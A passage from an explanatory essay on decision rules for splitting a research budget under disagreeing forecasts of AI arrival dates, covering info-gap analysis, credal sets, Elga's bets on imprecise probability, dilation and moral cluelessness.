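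Mark Burgman, a co-author of the rhinoceros study, defended a more limited use: once a manager has committed to a plan, checking how far off the estimates behind it could be. Sniedovich answered that ecologists had used info-gap analysis to find robust plans under severe uncertainty, not just to check plans they had already chosen. The rhinoceros study did use it to find robust plans, but the limited use is easier to defend for an AI budget. A board about to spend everything on early-date work would learn that an expected value of 5 requires the early date to have a probability of at least 0.375, and could ask whether it believes the probability is that high.

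### Possible uses for AI forecasts

No published study appears to apply info-gap analysis to the arrival date of AI. Ben-Haim's work on forecasting comes closest, because it deals with systems that may soon stop behaving as they have so far. One of his examples is predicting the European Central Bank's interest rates just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, before the bank had changed its policy. He proves that a model that fits past data slightly worse can be more robust than the one that fits best.

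Suppose a measure of AI progress, now at 1, has been growing by 5% a year, and there are reasons to expect faster growth. A forecaster wants next year's prediction to be within 0.1 of the truth. Predicting 5% growth succeeds if actual growth is between 5% and 15%. Predicting 10% succeeds if growth is anywhere from 5% to 20%, although it fits the record less well. Predicting 10% is more robust only if the forecaster knows that growth will speed up. If growth is as likely to slow as to speed up, and by similar amounts, 5% is the most robust prediction. AI forecasters have good evidence of a recent acceleration, but governments could also impose a slowdown.

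A funder could also apply the method to the spending schedules that Cook calculated for median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. Suppose the funder gives the 2027 forecast a 70% chance of being right. If the required chance of success is 17%, the 2039 schedule meets it whichever forecast is right, while the 2027 schedule meets it only if the 70% is no more than 20 percentage points too high. If the requirement is 18%, the 2039 schedule fails under either forecast, and the 2027 schedule succeeds only if the 70% is no more than about 8 points too high. Raising the requirement by one percentage point therefore changes which schedule the method favors, although Cook's figures are far too imprecise to distinguish a 17% chance of success from an 18% one.

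## Rival AI forecasts treated as a set of probabilities

Info-gap analysis must start from a best guess. If one forecaster gives an early date a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, a funder may have no best guess, or one that deserves no special trust. The funder can instead keep both forecasts and look for a budget that makes sense given the whole set.

The philosopher Isaac Levi named such a set of probabilities a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee, an analogy that the philosopher James Joyce developed. Each member assigns an exact probability to every claim, and the person the committee represents accepts only what all the members accept. If the members put the chance of an early arrival date at 0.2 and 0.6, the funder believes the chance is above 0.1 but has no opinion on whether it is above 0.4. Levi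 and the statistician Peter Walley both distinguished this state, in which the evidence supports no exact probability, from not knowing which exact probability is correct.

A funder can build a set of probabilities, called a credal set, from published forecasts, but has to decide which forecasts to include and whether to add the probabilities between them. Levi thought a credal set should contain every mixture of its members, so a set containing forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 would also contain every probability between them.

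A set of probabilities can also come from exact figures. Suppose the funder accepts a probability of 0.8 that the technology will be ready by the early 2030s and a probability of 0.75 that no government slowdown will hold it back, but does not know how the two are related. The probability that both are true is at least 0.8 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.55 and at most 0.75. Multiplying the two probabilities to get 0.6 would assume that the events are independent, but a slowdown may be more likely if the technology is close.

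### What each rule does with the set

In the two-date example, as the probability p of an early date rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected value of spending the whole budget on early-date work rises from 3.6 to 6.8, and that of spending it all on long-horizon work falls from 6.6 to 3.8. Neither budget is better across the whole range, so the funder needs a rule for choosing when probabilities in the set favor different budgets. The table shows the share that each of five rules gives to early-date work.

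| A budget is acceptable if | Every value from 0.2 to 0.6 | Only 0.2 and 0.6 | Every value from 0.35 to 0.8 | Every value from 0.55 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is best under every member | None | None | None | 100% |
| It is best under at least one member | Any share | 0% or 100% | Any share | 100% |
| No other budget beats it under every member | Any share | Any share | Any share | 100% |
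| Its worst expected value is highest | 47% | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| Its largest expected regret is smallest | 50% | 50% | 89% | 100% |

The first rule requires every probability in the set to favor the same option, which happens only when they all lie on one side of the break-even probability of 0.4. In that case all five rules agree, and the funder does not need to settle on an exact probability.

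The second rule, which philosophers call "liberal", allows every split of the budget when the set includes 0.4, because every split has the same expected value at that probability. If the set contains only the two published figures, it allows only the two extreme splits. The third rule, maximality, allows every split in both cases. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) regards the rule's main fault as permitting options that are not best at any probability in the set. Its appeal is that it favours one option over another only when that option has the higher expected value at every probability in the set.

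The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward the fourth rule in 1989. It is maximin applied to expected values. If x is the share for early-date work, the worst case is p = 0.2 for large shares and p = 0.6 for small ones, and the two worst cases are equal when

6.6 − 3x = 3.8 + 3x, so x = 7/15, or about 47%

This split yields 5.2 under every probability in the set. Ordinary maximin gave the same split without any forecasts, and 7/15 is the choice for any set with probabilities on both sides of 0.4. Narrowing the range from 0.2–0.6 to 0.39–0.41 therefore leaves the split unchanged, but raising the lower end from 0.39 to 0.41 moves the whole budget to early-date work.

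The fifth rule compares each budget with the best one under the same member. The expected regret is 3x at p = 0.2 and 3(1 − x) at p = 0.6, so the funder splits the money equally and the largest expected regret is 1.5. More generally, for a range from a to b that includes 0.4, the share is

x = (b − 0.4) / (b − a)

This is the fraction of the range above the break-even probability. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives 60%, as ordinary minimax regret does. The result also depends on what regret is measured against. A funder who measures it against someone who knew the actual date, and then averages it under each probability in the range, gets 60% even for the range from 0.2 to 0.6, with a largest regret of 3.6.

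Mogensen and Thorstad object that most of these rules give individual members of the set too much influence. Under the liberal rule and maximality, one differing member is enough to keep an option permissible. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule depends only on the member least favorable to each option. If fifty forecasters said 0.6 and one said 0.2, the rule would still put 47% into early-date work. Counting the members on each side would avoid this, but it would reintroduce the hidden weights that were a problem for robust decision making.

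The rules' recommendations differ less when returns diminish. With the square-root payoffs from earlier and the range from 0.2 to 0.6, the fourth rule gives early-date work about 40% and the fifth about 48%. The liberal rule still allows any share from 12% to 84%.

### Averaging the forecasts instead

The simplest alternative is to average the forecasts and maximise expected value. The five forecasts tabulated earlier for the probability of an early date were about 0.16, 0.2, 0.5, 0.63 and a range whose midpoint is 0.5. Their average is 0.398, almost exactly the break-even probability. Leaving out the 2023 survey raises the average to 0.46, which moves the whole budget to early-date work, while leaving out Kokotajlo's forecast lowers it to 0.34 and moves everything to long-horizon work.

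With proportional payoffs, averaging the forecasts makes the decision depend heavily on which forecasters the funder consults. But with diminishing returns, an average of 0.4 leads to an even split, close to what the fifth rule recommends, and adding or dropping one forecaster moves only part of the money.

Averaging also discards information about the disagreement. Heal and Millner (2015) object to this in climate economics, where many models rest on roughly plausible assumptions and nobody is confident which is right. Standard decision theory merges the models into one summary distribution, so a decision maker's low confidence in that distribution has no effect on the choice. Levi made a similar point about committees, whose average opinion may be one that no member holds.

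An average can even create a connection that every forecaster denies. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to an early date and 0.2 to a certain party winning an election, while another gives 0.6 to both. Each considers the two events unrelated. The averages are 0.4 and 0.4, but the average probability of both happening is

(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.2

If the party wins, the averaged probability of early AI therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the funder puts everything into early-date work, even though neither forecaster thought the election was relevant.

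This is less absurd than it looks, because the second forecaster's better election forecast is some reason to trust that person more on AI too. The strength of that reason depends on how well skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI, and superforecasters' poor record on AI progress suggests that it carries over badly. Keeping a set of probabilities avoids the problem only if one drops Levi's requirement that the set include all mixtures, because the same averaged distribution is one of those mixtures.

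### Reasons to refuse an exact figure

A forecaster who has to name a median date for transformative AI may waver between 2040 and 2050, with reasons for each but no way to say which are stronger. Writing down 2045 gives an exact answer, but nothing the forecaster knows favours it over 2044 or 2047. Asked to choose between 2030 and 2060, the same person may have good grounds for rejecting 2060, because AI is progressing so fast. A range can show both which dates the forecaster cannot choose between and which ones the forecaster has reason to reject.

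Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from the amount of it. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin may also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. A single number can't distinguish these two states of belief, but a credal set can represent the first as exactly 0.5 and the second as a wide range.

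A defender of exact probabilities can reply that the two people would respond differently to new evidence. One more toss would hardly change the first person's estimate but would change the second's a good deal. This captures the difference in their beliefs, but it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the familiar coin.

Daniel Ellsberg made this preference precise with an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities explains both. Some economists think people choose this way because they suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged it. That suspicion would not apply to a funder's decision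 about AI arrival dates.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga, whom Joyce credits with the picture of a committee, is also the best-known critic of imprecise probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that they offer no acceptable guide to action. Elga imagines two bets on rain, offered one immediately after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise, while the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees $5. But someone whose probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80% may regard each bet as optional, refuse both and end up with nothing.

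A foundation could do the same with two grants. In this invented case, each payoff is net of what the money could achieve elsewhere.

| Decision | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Expected value as p goes from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant only | −11 | 9 | 5 to −3 |
| Second grant only | 13 | −7 | −3 to 5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 throughout |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 throughout |

Anyone with an exact probability p would accept at least one of the two grants, because the first is worth making if p is below 0.45 and the second if p is above 0.35. A board that considers the whole range of probabilities could reject both, even though making both is better than making neither at either date.

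Elga considers several possible solutions. The board could use the midpoint of its range, but it would be strange if evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.4 supported betting at exactly those odds. Rejecting the first grant could narrow the board's range to the probabilities that justify the rejection, but then the board's beliefs would change without any new evidence. Elga compares this to becoming confident of rain because one has put on a poncho.

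The board could also judge the two decisions as a sequence, or plan to make the second grant if it rejects the first. Elga replies that the second grant has the same consequences whether or not the board considered an earlier one. If the board cares only about consequences, that history should not affect its decision.

Critics soon found a gap in the argument, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives the right answer if the person looks ahead. If a board has made the first grant, its worst expected value is −3 without the second grant and 2 with it, so it would make the second. If it has rejected the first, it would reject the second too and get 0. A board that foresees this makes both grants, because 2 is better than 0. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also defends imprecise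 decision rules against Elga.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both bets. They also object that Elga's reasoning could equally be used to prove that any two goods can be compared. Even if every decision rule had faults, it would not follow that vague evidence supports exact beliefs.

In a comment on Grilo's 2026 forum post about Elga's paper, a reader argued that someone who knows both bets are coming should compare four options (either bet, both or neither) and can discard "neither" at once. The reader later conceded that this is close to judging the bets as a sequence. Elga's objection about sequences therefore still needs an answer as a claim about perfect rationality. A foundation can avoid most of the practical trouble by deciding on both grants at the same meeting. If the second proposal arrives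 unexpectedly a year later, the foundation can't do this and may lose a gain it would have secured by using exact probabilities.

### When new evidence widens the range

Learning something can make imprecise beliefs less precise, an effect called dilation. An example from the philosopher Roger White can be adapted to AI dates. A friend who knows when AI will arrive takes a fair coin and writes the true answer, "early" or "late", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin and it lands with "early" showing.

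Before looking, the funder gave heads a probability of exactly 0.5. Now that "early" is showing, the coin is heads only if "early" is the true answer, so the probability of heads equals the probability of early AI, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. If "late" had been showing, the probability of heads would have ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. Either way, an exact probability becomes a range, and the funder knew beforehand that it would.

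The usual reply is that every committee member has reasoned correctly. A member who thinks early AI is unlikely should take the word "early" as evidence of tails, and a member who thinks it likely should take it as evidence of heads. They therefore have good reason to disagree about the coin after the toss, even though they agreed before it. The result seems strange mostly because a range of probabilities doesn't show how each member's opinion about the coin depends on their opinion about AI.

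This explains the beliefs but leaves a problem for decisions. Suppose the funder can bet on heads, winning 10 or losing 8. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 1, so the funder accepts it. Its worst expected value is −4.4 after seeing "early" and −0.8 after seeing "late", so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the funder refuses the bet either way. The funder would do better to pay up to 1 not to look, whereas for someone with exact probabilities, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Elga mentions this drawback of the rule when he admits that his original argument does not refute it.

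A very wide range has the opposite defect, because it may never change. If the funder starts with every probability from 0 to 1, each one can be updated correctly and the results will still fill the whole range. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* argues that this failure to learn is a reason not to spread belief over the whole interval, even when the funder has no relevant evidence.

The range from 0.2 to 0.6 does not have this problem. If new evidence is twice as likely in a world where AI comes early as in one where it comes late, the odds for every member of the set double and the range becomes roughly 0.33 to 0.75. If the evidence is three times as likely, the range becomes 0.43 to 0.82. All of it is then above 0.4, so every rule in the table puts the whole budget into early-date work.

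### End points and best guesses

The end points of a credal set look as arbitrary as any single figure. A funder who cannot justify 0.4 over 0.41 can hardly justify starting the range at 0.2 rather than 0.19. Defenders answer that the true boundaries are vague and the numbers only approximate them. Mogensen mentions one way to model this vagueness, in which a probability can belong to the set to some degree instead of being either in or out. Some arbitrariness remains, but the funder doesn't also have to choose arbitrarily within the range.

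Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the split changes only when an end point crosses 0.4, whereas the expected-regret share changes steadily, from 50% to 67% if the upper end rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested in 1982 that decision makers should rate each distribution for reliability and drop those with low ratings. A funder who kept only Metaculus and Kokotajlo, at 0.5 and 0.63, would put everything into early-date work. Adding Ord's 0.2 would bring back the 7/15 split under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, so the funder would have to justify including or excluding his forecast.

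The philosopher John Broome thinks all this is unnecessary. His advice on climate policy, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, is to keep to expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". In *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, Broome (2012) points out that the theory's axioms don't require objective probabilities, so a subjective best guess is enough. Because a small chance of catastrophe may be the most important consideration, as he explains in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, this doesn't mean planning for the most likely outcome.

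The main worry about this advice, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that a plan that is best on the funder's guess may be very bad under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. For example, putting everything into early-date work is very bad if the funder's guess is 0.5 but the right probability is 0.2. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change responds to such doubts by reporting ranges of likelihood with a level of confidence.

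Defenders of credal sets also reject the axiom that a rational person can always rank two options or call them equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguished being indifferent from being undecided. If a donor adds a small bonus to the payoff from early-date work, a funder who was indifferent at p = 0.4 should switch everything to that work. A funder who was undecided because forecasts range from 0.2 to 0.6 can value the bonus and still be undecided.

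Still, the board has to approve some budget, and the more permissive rules allow any budget when the board is undecided. Broome's method always gives an answer. It is most attractive when returns diminish and a moderate error in the guess does little harm. A funder facing an all-or-nothing choice has more reason to want a rule that uses the whole range.

### Doubt about the date and doubt about doing good

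Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is modest compared with the uncertainty that some philosophers see in all attempts to do good. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), divides the problem into simple and complex cases. A story that Mogensen retells illustrates the simple kind. Johann Kühberger is said to have saved another boy, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. A rescuer has no more reason to expect that the child will become a tyrant than that he will stop one, so these possibilities cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

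In complex cases, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bed nets. Saving children may make the future population larger or smaller, and either change could be good or bad. Private donations may also have political effects on public health services. These indirect effects could outweigh the lives saved.

Mogensen applies this to charities. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, by GiveWell's 2018 estimate, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spent about $7,500 to grant one sick child's wish. But the later consequences of each donation may matter far more than the immediate ones. If the evidence about them supports only a wide set of probabilities, granting the wish may do more expected good under some of those probabilities. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing the most good then has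 no obligation to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

Mogensen presents this as a challenge that supporters of effective altruism should face, but does not claim that it is unanswerable. One could reject maximality, or decide that the conclusion is less plausible than the premises. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* proposes breaking the bed-net question into parts, such as whether a short-run change in fertility lasts, and estimating each. This helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But if three probabilities each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their product can be anywhere from 0.064 to 0.216, so relative uncertainty can grow with each step in the calculation.

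Imprecision about the date is a milder problem because both kinds of work in the two-date example do some good whenever AI arrives. Every way of dividing the budget has an expected value of at least 3.6, so spending the money is always better than leaving it unspent. Each kind of work also does best at a different date, so a split can guarantee 5.2.

Neither is true when the funder is unsure whether an action helps at all. Suppose a campaign to pause AI is worth 10 if it reduces the risk of catastrophe and −10 if it backfires, and the funder's probability that it helps ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Its expected value then ranges from −1 to 3. Under maximality, the funder may either run the campaign or do nothing, while under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the funder should do nothing. Spending half as much only halves the possible gain and the possible harm.

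Funding a second project can sometimes remove the doubt. The reader who defended comparing four options gives an example in which climate policy may slow economic growth and growth may worsen the climate. If one grant adds 5 to the climate and takes 2 from growth, and another adds 5 to growth and takes 2 from the climate, making both grants adds 3 to each. But a funder would need to find projects whose side effects offset each other, and long-run effects are often too unclear for that.

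If work planned for the wrong date does harm, as spending on AI companies might, uncertainty about the date can also make it uncertain whether the work does good. If the late payoff were −4 instead of 2, early-date work would have an expected value of −1.2 at p = 0.2 and 4.4 at p = 0.6. The disagreement between forecasters would then affect whether to make such a grant at all, as well as its size.
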